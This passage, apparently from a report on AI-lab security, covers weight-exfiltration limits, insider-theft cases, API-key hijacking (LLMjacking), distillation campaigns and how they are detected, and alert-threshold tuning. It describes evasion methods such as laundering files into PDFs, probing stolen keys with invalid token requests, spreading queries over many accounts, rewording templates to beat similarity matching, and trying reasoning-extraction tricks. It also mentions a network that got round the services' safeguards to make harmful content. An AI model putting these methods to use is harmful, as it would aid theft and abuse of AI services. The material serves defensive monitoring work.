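The SOC has more than two weeks to notice the copying at the lowest rate, but at the highest rate the weights could be fully copied out before an analyst had finished with the first alert.

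Anthropic said it expected to lower its limits over time, until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult even for someone who had broken deep into its systems. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table it is closest to.

A lab can't lower the limit on outgoing data indefinitely, because customers' answers leave by the same route. A hundred million answers a day at 4 kilobytes each come to 400 gigabytes, or an average of 37 megabits per second. An intruder who could use the same amount of bandwidth without being noticed would need five days to copy the 2 terabytes of weights. Storing each number in the weights with 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, and copying it would take a little over a day. Training snapshots are less of a problem because they can stay inside the protected network, where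 they don't count towards the limit.

The limits also work better against outsiders than against trusted staff. Anthropic's policy at the time did not require the ASL-3 standard to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. No usable limit protects algorithmic secrets, because even at 10 megabits per second, a 5-kilobyte recipe takes only 4 milliseconds to send.

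### Linwei Ding at Google

The first of the three court cases involved secrets of this smaller kind. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its AI models. In the original indictment, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account over roughly a year, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

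Ding copied text from the files into Apple's Notes program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Data-loss prevention tools often identify a protected file by its name, its label or a fingerprint of its contents, and a PDF made from pasted text differs from the original in all three. Endpoint telemetry could still show a notes program creating many PDFs on a software engineer's laptop, though few teams would have thought to write a rule to detect this.

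Volume was no help either, since five hundred files in a year is only about two per working day. A cumulative sum of uploads to personal accounts might have worked, because most staff should normally upload almost nothing to them. With a mean of 0, k = 0.5 and a limit of 15, two files a day would raise an alarm on day 11, after 22 files. Telling personal accounts from work accounts may have been unusually hard for Google, whose employees use Google's cloud both at work and at home.

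Google had records of Ding's uploads long before it searched them. According to the indictment, the main series of uploads ran from May 2022 to May 2023. ABC News reports that Google was alerted in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded some files, and an internal investigator confronted him. He said he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. Later that month he resigned, and Google learned that he had presented his own company to investors in China. According to the indictment, Google searched the history of his network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one.

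The December alert was therefore a real detection that led to the wrong conclusion. Searching the previous two years at that point would probably have resolved the question and required no new technology.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

The AI company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, after accepting a job at OpenAI, and resigned three days later. It also alleged that he renamed and compressed files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs.

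xAI says it found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect data theft. That was 17 days after the copying and two weeks after he resigned. If that is right, deleting the laptop's logs didn't hide the copying because the security software kept separate logs. The software apparently recorded the copying, but nobody acted on it at the time.

Employers commonly review the past 30 to 90 days of an employee's account activity as soon as the employee resigns. In this case the relevant records would have been three days old. The review can't stop people from copying files before they give notice, but it can let the employer start recovering the files before the person returns their laptop.

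These are xAI's allegations in a civil case. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI separately. Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), a running record of that suit, reports that a judge dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. Neither decision settled whether xAI's account of what Li did was true.

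### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty.

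Cloud logs don't record a microphone behind a television, but prosecutors say the preparation left traces. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports, citing court documents, that about six weeks earlier Alfozan asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. OpenAI had not answered Gioino's question about whether those queries alerted anyone before staff found the device.

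Prosecutors later cited more searches. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a court filing that mentions internal searches about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying a Fortune report, says investigators also reported access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and queries in an internal tool about a Saudi ministry and the state AI company HUMAIN.

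A useful rule for such queries would be hard to write in advance. If 5,000 employees each ask an assistant 20 questions a day, and one question in a thousand is about meeting rooms, a rule that flags those questions would send the SOC 100 false alarms a day from people booking meetings. The same logs became much more useful once staff had found a device in a particular room, because an investigator could look for people who had asked about that type of room and had also been near the device.

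OpenAI says it used AI to identify the culprit but has not explained how. Much of the published evidence comes from cameras. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), the room had no camera when someone installed the device, but other cameras recorded Alfozan nearby. Gioino gives ten different days in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it recorded him checking behind the television. The complaint also relies on prompts about building a recorder, which came from a chatbot account linked to his wife. Unless someone used that account on a company device or network, OpenAI's monitoring of staff would not normally have covered it.

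The case has become less clear since the arrest. OpenAI said publicly that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. In November, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage or stolen trade secrets. A week later they told the court that one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. Having such material doesn't prove theft, since engineers work with trade secrets every day.

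The judge said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", released him on a $1 million bond and set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to ask for a delay. Prosecutors then asked a court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

### The objection from staff and whistleblowers

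Someone preparing to report a safety problem may behave much like someone stealing data. Both may open projects outside their own work, search for documents on one subject, save copies and write to people outside the company. A detector that caught every thief would also flag many people preparing such reports. Even if the company never acted on these alerts, staff who knew about the monitoring might stop asking questions or talking to outside experts.

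OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 made this worry public. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company's statement of 1 October that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had broken its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) confirms the dismissals and reports both sides of the dispute.

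The three researchers think OpenAI fired them over their safety work. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents that summer. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his posts about the firing. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak freely.

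OpenAI rejected this account. Its fuller statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a thorough investigation and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company said that the decisions were unrelated to raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them, and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

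Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. OpenAI didn't explain which documents were involved or whether its investigation used access logs, messages or something else, so the case isn't direct evidence about monitoring. It does show why the objection is reasonable, because when a company gives no details, its staff have to guess what it was watching and what it objected to, and cautious people will guess broadly.

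A lab without monitoring has to trust everyone who can open its files, and Ding's case shows the risk of doing so. Logs can also clear employees after a leak by showing that they never opened the document. The most useful signals for protecting weights are fairly unintrusive, since counting the gigabytes that leave a storage bucket doesn't involve reading anyone's messages. Objections to monitoring are much stronger when it covers the content of communications, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve for level 4.

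### Safeguards on the monitoring

A purpose limit is a written rule about what the SOC may use its records for, such as investigating theft and intrusion. It should also name prohibited uses, such as rating someone's performance or finding out who spoke to a regulator. A written rule can't prevent misuse by itself, so it needs technical controls to back it up.

Monitoring tools can hide developers' names from analysts. Microsoft's insider-risk product, for example, replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default. An analyst might see that "User 4172" has read 60 gigabytes, and need a second person's approval to learn who that is. This reduces favouritism and idle curiosity, but in a team of six, a list of the files that User 4172 opened may be enough to identify them.

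A lab should also log the SOC's own searches and have someone outside the SOC review them. Otherwise an executive could ask a friendly analyst for a list of everyone who had emailed METR, and nobody else would know. For agreed channels to regulators and outside assessors, a lab could record the volume of data but not the content. A thief might still use such a channel to send out a short secret, but a size limit would at least keep the model weights from leaving through it.

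Data-protection law already requires some of this. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, employers need a specific and legitimate purpose for collecting personal data and must not keep it longer than that purpose requires. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to inform staff, choose the least intrusive method that works and assess the risks before they begin any high-risk monitoring.

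Staff in the United States have no equally broad federal protection. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety staff at AI developers who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to outside groups such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to one may have to rely on other laws or company policy.

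The duty to delete data conflicts with the need to catch people who steal files slowly. Google's search of Ding's history worked only because the records still existed. The cumulative-sum test eases this conflict a little because it needs only one daily total per account, which the SIEM can keep under a pseudonym long after it deletes the file names. But if the test raises an alarm, an investigator will want the deleted file names, so a lab has good reason to keep full records for its most sensitive storage areas longer and restrict who can search them.

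## How unusual use of a model API is detected

Investigators trace a model API request to a key rather than to a named employee. Labs have published more about API misuse than about most other areas of their monitoring, but much of this material comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can check very little of it.

### What an API request log holds

Labs don't publish their internal log formats, but their bills, usage dashboards and investigation reports suggest fields like these, shown here with invented values:

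| Field | Value | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Ends in 7f3a | Which credential made the request |
| Account | No. 20418, opened 2 October | Who pays, and how |
| Network address | 198.51.100.77 | Where the request came from, or the last proxy it passed through |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 03:12:44 UTC | Working hours, bursts and gaps |
| Model | The lab's largest | A change in what the customer uses |
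| Tokens in and out | 1,840 and 6,210 | Cost, and whether the user wants long answers |
| Result | Success | Failed or refused attempts |
| Prompt and answer | Kept for 30 days, or not at all | What the user wanted |
| Derived label | "Asks for hidden reasoning: 0.91" | The same, in less detail |

A derived label is the output of a classifier that reads an API request while the lab processes it. The lab can keep the label after deleting the request's text.

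A customer's history is a good baseline for detecting a thief who uses their key, because it shows honest use. It doesn't help when the customer is the adversary, because an account opened for distillation may show the same pattern of use from its first day.

### Stolen keys and LLMjacking

Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* defines LLMjacking as hijacking language models by stealing API keys. Thieves often find keys that programmers have left in public code or apps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. In related break-ins, attackers stole AI keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

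Suppose a company's customer-support tool sends 5 million tokens a day to a small model from two cloud servers, mostly in office hours. At $1 per million tokens, this costs $5 a day. One Saturday at 03:00, requests using the same key start arriving from a home broadband address for the lab's largest model, which costs $10 per million tokens. By morning, these requests have used 200 million tokens, which cost $2,000.

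Suppose an API key shows four unusual signals within an hour: a new network, a new model, a sudden rise in spending and use at an odd hour. Each could have a harmless cause, such as a move to another cloud region, a model upgrade, a product launch or an overnight batch job, but all four together are much harder to explain. The network is often the best single signal, because a key kept on a server is normally used from only a few addresses. But if a developer puts the key inside a phone app, legitimate requests can come from anywhere, and thieves can easily extract the key.

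Errors can give an earlier warning than a spending alert. *LLMjacking* (2024), by Sysdig, the security company that coined the term, describes how attackers tested stolen cloud credentials by requesting an answer of −1 tokens. An "access denied" error meant that the credentials couldn't reach the model, while an error about the invalid number meant that they could. These tests produce no answer and therefore no charge, so a spending alert would miss them. Sysdig estimated that later use of the stolen credentials could cost a victim over $46,000 a day.

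Storm-2139 is a criminal network that resold stolen access to AI services. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' Azure OpenAI keys to produce illicit content. It found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, and it sued ten people that December. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, providers and end users. Members altered the services to get around safeguards and resold access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities.

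In its court complaint, Microsoft describes a reverse proxy, software that in this scheme forwards many users' requests with stolen credentials. A provider's log would therefore show the proxy's address instead of the users'. One defendant's version allegedly used what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and another's worked with Azure OpenAI, so no single provider would have seen all the traffic.

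The key's owner and the lab each know things that the other doesn't:

| Question | Key's owner | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the key use, and of which model? | Yes, often with a delay | Yes |
| Does a product launch explain the rise? | Yes | No |
| Where did the requests come from? | Sometimes | Yes |
| What did the thief ask? | Only if someone stored the text and shares it | If it kept the text |
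| Did the same address use other customers' keys? | No | Yes |

Customers who reach a model through Amazon's cloud can find a request's source address in CloudTrail. Other customers may have only the usage dashboard. The lab is better placed to notice the theft, but it usually has to ask the owner whether the use is legitimate. A spending cap limits the damage in the meantime. With a cap of $50 a day, the thief in the example would have got 5 million tokens instead of 200 million.

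### Anthropic's report of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Signals that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive answers | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing |
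| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

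Anthropic published an approximation of a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst might write the same prompt, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The other signs Anthropic lists are very high volume in a few areas and content that is especially useful for training AI models.

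MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try new models quickly, so the move alone would be weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when accounts with no apparent connection switch together.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. But it published its conclusions without the logs behind them. It also used the report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company couldn't precisely measure how much the campaigns had improved the Chinese models. None of the three companies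 had replied to Fox News by the time of publication. CNN also asked them for comment, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

### What OpenAI, Google and US agencies added

Earlier that month, OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Liu reports that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the allegations. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. That is far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, and a large business customer could send 100,000 queries in a day.

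In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. The letter was sent before that period ended, so the totals don't show how much of the increase was new traffic and how much was traffic Anthropic had missed before.

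The September report accuses seven Chinese labs, including the three from February, and describes two methods that are much harder to detect. DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers to those customers and saved at least some of the exchanges. Those requests looked like ordinary use because they came from real people with real tasks. SenseTime allegedly bought saved conversations from data vendors. A distiller who buys conversations sends no requests, so the model provider's log contains only requests from the reseller's customers.

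Some campaigns did show early warning signs. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, then launched a larger attack using the few tricks that had worked. A burst of refused requests that use different methods for the same purpose is therefore worth an alert.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on the large-scale distillation of US models by Chinese AI companies. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and call distillation the core of their development strategy.

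Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek distilled several US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But those US models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies give no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

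China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions in June. Independent researchers also expressed doubt, pointing to a lack of evidence after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling a Claude model to build Kimi K3, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

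The critics' strongest point is about how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, because API logs can show that someone collected Claude's answers but not how much those answers improved another model.

### Early research on model extraction

Academic work on the problem began with smaller models. Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers. Early attackers who tried this on image classifiers often had too few real images to use as queries, so they made more by slightly altering the ones they had.

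Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) designed *PRADA* to detect model extraction attacks. For each query, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier query that received the same answer. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker's altered copies of earlier queries lie at unusual distances from the originals, so PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test finds that the distances no longer fit a bell curve. In the researchers' tests, it detected every extraction attack known at the time without a false positive.

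The Knockoff Nets attack (2019) used ordinary photographs, which don't have the artificial spacing that PRADA detects. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for photographs unlike those that honest customers send, and shows that an attacker with access to more realistic images could evade known defences.

SEAT (2021), a later detector, closes accounts that send many similar queries. Its designers found that it made extraction 3.8 to 16 times as expensive, even for attackers who adapted to it. However, an attacker who saves millions of dollars in training costs may be willing to pay more for the queries.

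*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient detector that examines only the queries can reliably stop extraction without interfering with honest customers. The proof applies to models that a modest decision tree can represent. It doesn't cover large language models directly, but detection is probably harder for them because they accept almost any text as a normal query.

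Labs therefore also look at what a prompt tries to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI labs, describes attackers who ask a model to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning, or to grade another model's answers. Both kinds of request can produce training data, but they are also common in honest research, so a single flagged prompt is weak evidence of an attack.

### Why scoring single accounts fails

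Dividing the traffic in Anthropic's September report by the number of accounts shows how ordinary each account could look:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

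A developer with a coding tool can easily make more than six requests a day. Some accounts may have been much busier than average, but a limit of 1,000 requests per account would not have stopped any of these campaigns if they had spread their traffic evenly across accounts.

The lab has to find out which accounts belong together. Payment cards, sign-up times, network addresses and prompts all help, but they differ greatly in strength. One way to combine them is to compare how often two accounts in the same pool share a feature with how often two unrelated accounts do. With invented figures:

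| Shared feature | Unrelated pairs | Pairs in one pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 2,000 |
| Hosting company | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| Sign-up date | 1 in 300 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Rare prompt template | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10 | 9,000 |

If 1,000 of a lab's 2 million accounts belong to the pool, the odds that two random accounts both belong to it are about 1 to 4 million. If the two accounts share a card, a hosting company and a sign-up date, the odds are multiplied by 2,000 × 10 × 30 = 600,000, but the probability is still only about 13%. If they also share the template, it rises above 99.9%. The calculation assumes that these features are independent, which would not hold for two colleagues who share a company card and a sign-up date.

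If accounts start and stop together or carry nearly equal loads, that can be further evidence that a proxy service is dividing requests among them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the agencies' advisory, such as round-the-clock use without the variation of human activity, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

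Banning accounts can also reveal their links to other accounts. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved quickly to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Accounts that share a proxy service can therefore serve different customers, which makes attribution harder.

Once the lab has linked pairs of accounts, software can gather them into groups. The lab has to leave weak links out of this step. If everyone on a university network counted as linked, one student who used a proxy service could connect thousands of honest accounts to a distillation campaign.

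Distillers can remove many of the details that link their accounts to them. Anthropic found that Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential network addresses. According to Help Net Security, operators also strip identifying information from their requests. The method that connected Moonshot's accounts to its senior staff in February may therefore soon stop working.

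### 1,000 accounts and one prompt template

Suppose a lab investigates any account that sends more than 1,000 requests a day. A distiller opens 1,000 accounts, each with its own card and address, and sends 900 requests a day from each. No account reaches the limit, but the distiller collects 900,000 answers a day.

Every prompt has the same 100 words of instructions, with a different 10-word task in the middle. The lab can compare prompts by splitting each into overlapping runs of five words. A 110-word prompt has 106 such runs, and changing the task alters 14 of them. Two of the distiller's prompts therefore have 92 runs in common. Their similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of different runs in the two prompts together:

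92 / (106 + 106 − 92) ≈ 0.77

Two unrelated prompts usually score close to zero.

Comparing every pair would take far too long. With 50 million requests a day, there are more than a quadrillion pairs. A technique called MinHash instead reduces each prompt to a short signature, here 100 numbers, chosen so that similar prompts have many numbers in common. The software cuts the signature into 20 blocks of five numbers and compares two prompts only if at least one block is identical. For prompts with similarity s, the chance of that is:

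1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

The chance of a match is about 99.8% for two of the distiller's prompts and 0.6% for two prompts with a similarity of 0.2. The software can then group matching prompts and count the accounts that sent them. The distiller's template appears in prompts from 1,000 accounts.

That count alone isn't enough for a ban, because popular software also sends the same instructions for all its users. The lab has to look at the accounts as well:

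| Invented group | Accounts | Requests a day | Share of the accounts' traffic | Accounts opened in the same two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distiller | 1,000 | 900,000 | 98% | 91% |
| Popular coding tool | 40,000 | 6 million | 35% | 4% |
| One company's chatbot | 3 | 500,000 | 99% | 33% |

Only the distiller has many new accounts that use the API in almost the same way. The coding tool has far more accounts, but their owners joined at different times and also use the API for other things. The chatbot sends little except its template, but its three accounts belong to one known company.

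The distiller could then have another model reword the instructions for each account, so that the runs of five words would no longer match. The lab could compare embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but these also group honest customers who want the same thing. The distiller could also mix in unrelated requests, as in the 20,000-account network that Anthropic described, which would lower the template's share of each account's traffic.

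### Honest customers who look like distillers

Several kinds of legitimate customer produce the same patterns:

- An evaluator (someone who tests models) may send one template 50,000 times over a weekend, with a new question each time, and then nothing for a month.
- A hospital may generate thousands of fictional patient notes to train a small program that sorts its mail. Whether that breaks the lab's terms depends on the contract, since labs mainly want to stop customers from building competing models.
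- A reseller or an app with users worldwide may run around the clock and reach its maximum usage on the first day.

SecureWorld notes that behavioural rules can wrongly flag or wrongly clear such cases. It is often better to check whether the customer hides who they are, since evaluators and hospitals rarely need hundreds of false names or residential proxies. Anthropic says its systems can require identity verification when they detect signals of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and that it bans accounts that fail. Asking a suspicious customer to identify themselves does much less harm than banning them, although some honest people, such as dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous.

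Resellers could include a pseudonym for each end user with every request, which some APIs allow. The lab could then block one abusive user without cutting off the reseller's other users. But a reseller that profits from distillation can invent the pseudonyms.

The US agencies also recommend making answers less useful to suspected distillers without alerting them, for instance by limiting the depth of reasoning or switching the user to a weaker model. But if a lab mistakes an independent evaluator for a distiller, the weaker answers could distort published test results without anyone knowing. According to SecureWorld, the agencies want labs to tell safety researchers and evaluators about such changes, which labs can do only if they have identified these people correctly. Honest heavy users may also wonder whether their answers have been made worse.

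### Customer privacy and zero-retention contracts

Finding a shared template requires reading prompts, which may contain medical records, legal advice or a company's source code. Many business customers therefore want zero data retention, a contract under which the lab doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them.

When an account uses a zero-retention service, a classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators can't later read what the account asked. In one case from Anthropic's September report, a research platform in a region where Claude isn't available used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request about altering the chikungunya virus, which led to an investigation. The platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention service, where Anthropic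 could learn more. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners.

Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biological abilities needs some data retention. Because a lab has other reasons to want its customers' data, customers can reasonably ask for limits on who may read it and for what purpose. According to the same report, requests that Chinese companies had allegedly forwarded to Claude included names, email addresses, live passwords and police data, often from people who didn't know that Anthropic would receive them.

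As a compromise, the lab could calculate the derived label and the MinHash signature while it processes a request, then delete the text. The comparison in the 1,000-account example would still work, because it uses only signatures. But someone who already has a document can calculate its signature and check whether a customer sent it, so signatures aren't anonymous. The lab would therefore need to mention them in the contract, protect them with a secret key and delete them after a few weeks.

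Sharing evidence between companies raises a similar problem. The NSA, CISA and the FBI urge model makers, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, since a distiller who spreads requests over five companies may look harmless to each. SecureWorld points out that competing labs have no established way to do this, and that the agencies' advisory doesn't say what legal protection they would have. Sharing network addresses and payment card fingerprints would reveal less about honest customers than sharing prompts, and might be enough to link the distiller's accounts.

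## How thresholds are tuned and alerts are triaged

The cumulative-sum test, the travel check and the search for shared prompt templates all need a threshold. Setting it too low gives the SOC more alerts than it can read, and setting it too high lets thefts go unnoticed. Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Anthropic has published some figures on how it triages its alerts. The other evidence comes from universities, other organisations' SOCs and simulations.

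### Nine real alerts among ten thousand

Suppose a lab records 10 million events a day and 10 of them are malicious. The base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, is then one in a million. A detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. (CrowdStrike's graph model flagged about that share of events at its largest test organisation.) Each day the detector raises:

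10 × 0.9 = 9 real alerts

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false positives

Fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. At twenty minutes each, reading them all would keep more than 400 analysts busy on eight-hour shifts. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only nine false positives a day:

9 / 9,999,990 ≈ 1 in 1.1 million

Catching all ten malicious events instead of nine would barely change the precision. Almost everything depends on the false-positive rate.

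Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument with Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alert | no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of an attack given an alert, which is the precision. Axelsson considered a small network with a million records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were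 false.

A lab can't choose how often people attack it, but it can choose what the detector scores. This table keeps the same 90% and 0.1% throughout:

| What the detector scores | Number a day | Malicious | Real alerts | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every event | 10 million | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Reads of the weights bucket | 200,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 200 | 2.2% |
| Each employee's whole day | 2,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |

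The detector on the weights bucket misses the five malicious events elsewhere, and a score for a whole day can hide a theft that took ten minutes. The last row is based on one malicious employee every day. If that happened only one day a month, there would be about 60 false positives for each real alert, and precision would fall to 1.5%.

### Starting from the number of alerts a team can read

Thresholds can be set according to how many alerts the analysts have time to triage. Four analysts who each spend six hours a day on triage can review 72 alerts at twenty minutes each. Planning for 50 leaves spare time for days when more alerts arrive or reviews take longer.

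*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compares detectors in this way, in a simulated company with 200 staff and about 415,000 events a day. These are some of the results:

| Method | Attacks found | False positives a day | Attacks found if the limit is 10 false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns for single events | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Correlation rules | 69% | 4,310 | 0% |
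| Correlation rules with exceptions for known behaviour | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Combined signals, with rare ones counting more | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Combined signals from rules with exceptions, linked through a graph | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The fixed patterns found the most attacks but would be useless to a team that can only investigate ten false alarms. The simulated company had about 36 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would expect, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages.

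The team then divides its 50 alerts among the detectors. Looking at the alerts just above each threshold helps, because a small change would add or remove these. Suppose 1 in 200 of these borderline alerts from the weights-copying detector has led to action, compared with 1 in 5,000 from the detector for first access to a project. The team should lower the threshold for weights-copying and raise the one for first access until an extra alert from either is about equally useful. An alert about the weights should also count for more because the possible loss is larger.

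To turn a detector's share of the alert budget into a threshold, the team can run the detector on old logs. If it may raise 10 alerts a day and the team has 60 days of scores, the threshold is the 600th-highest score. This assumes that the next 60 days will resemble the last 60. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, thresholds chosen on three simulated periods kept false positives close to ten a day on average over seven later periods. But for each of the better methods, false positives exceeded the limit in two to four of those periods.

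Tied scores can also break a budget. If a rule gives 40 alerts the same score, the threshold lets in all 40 or none.

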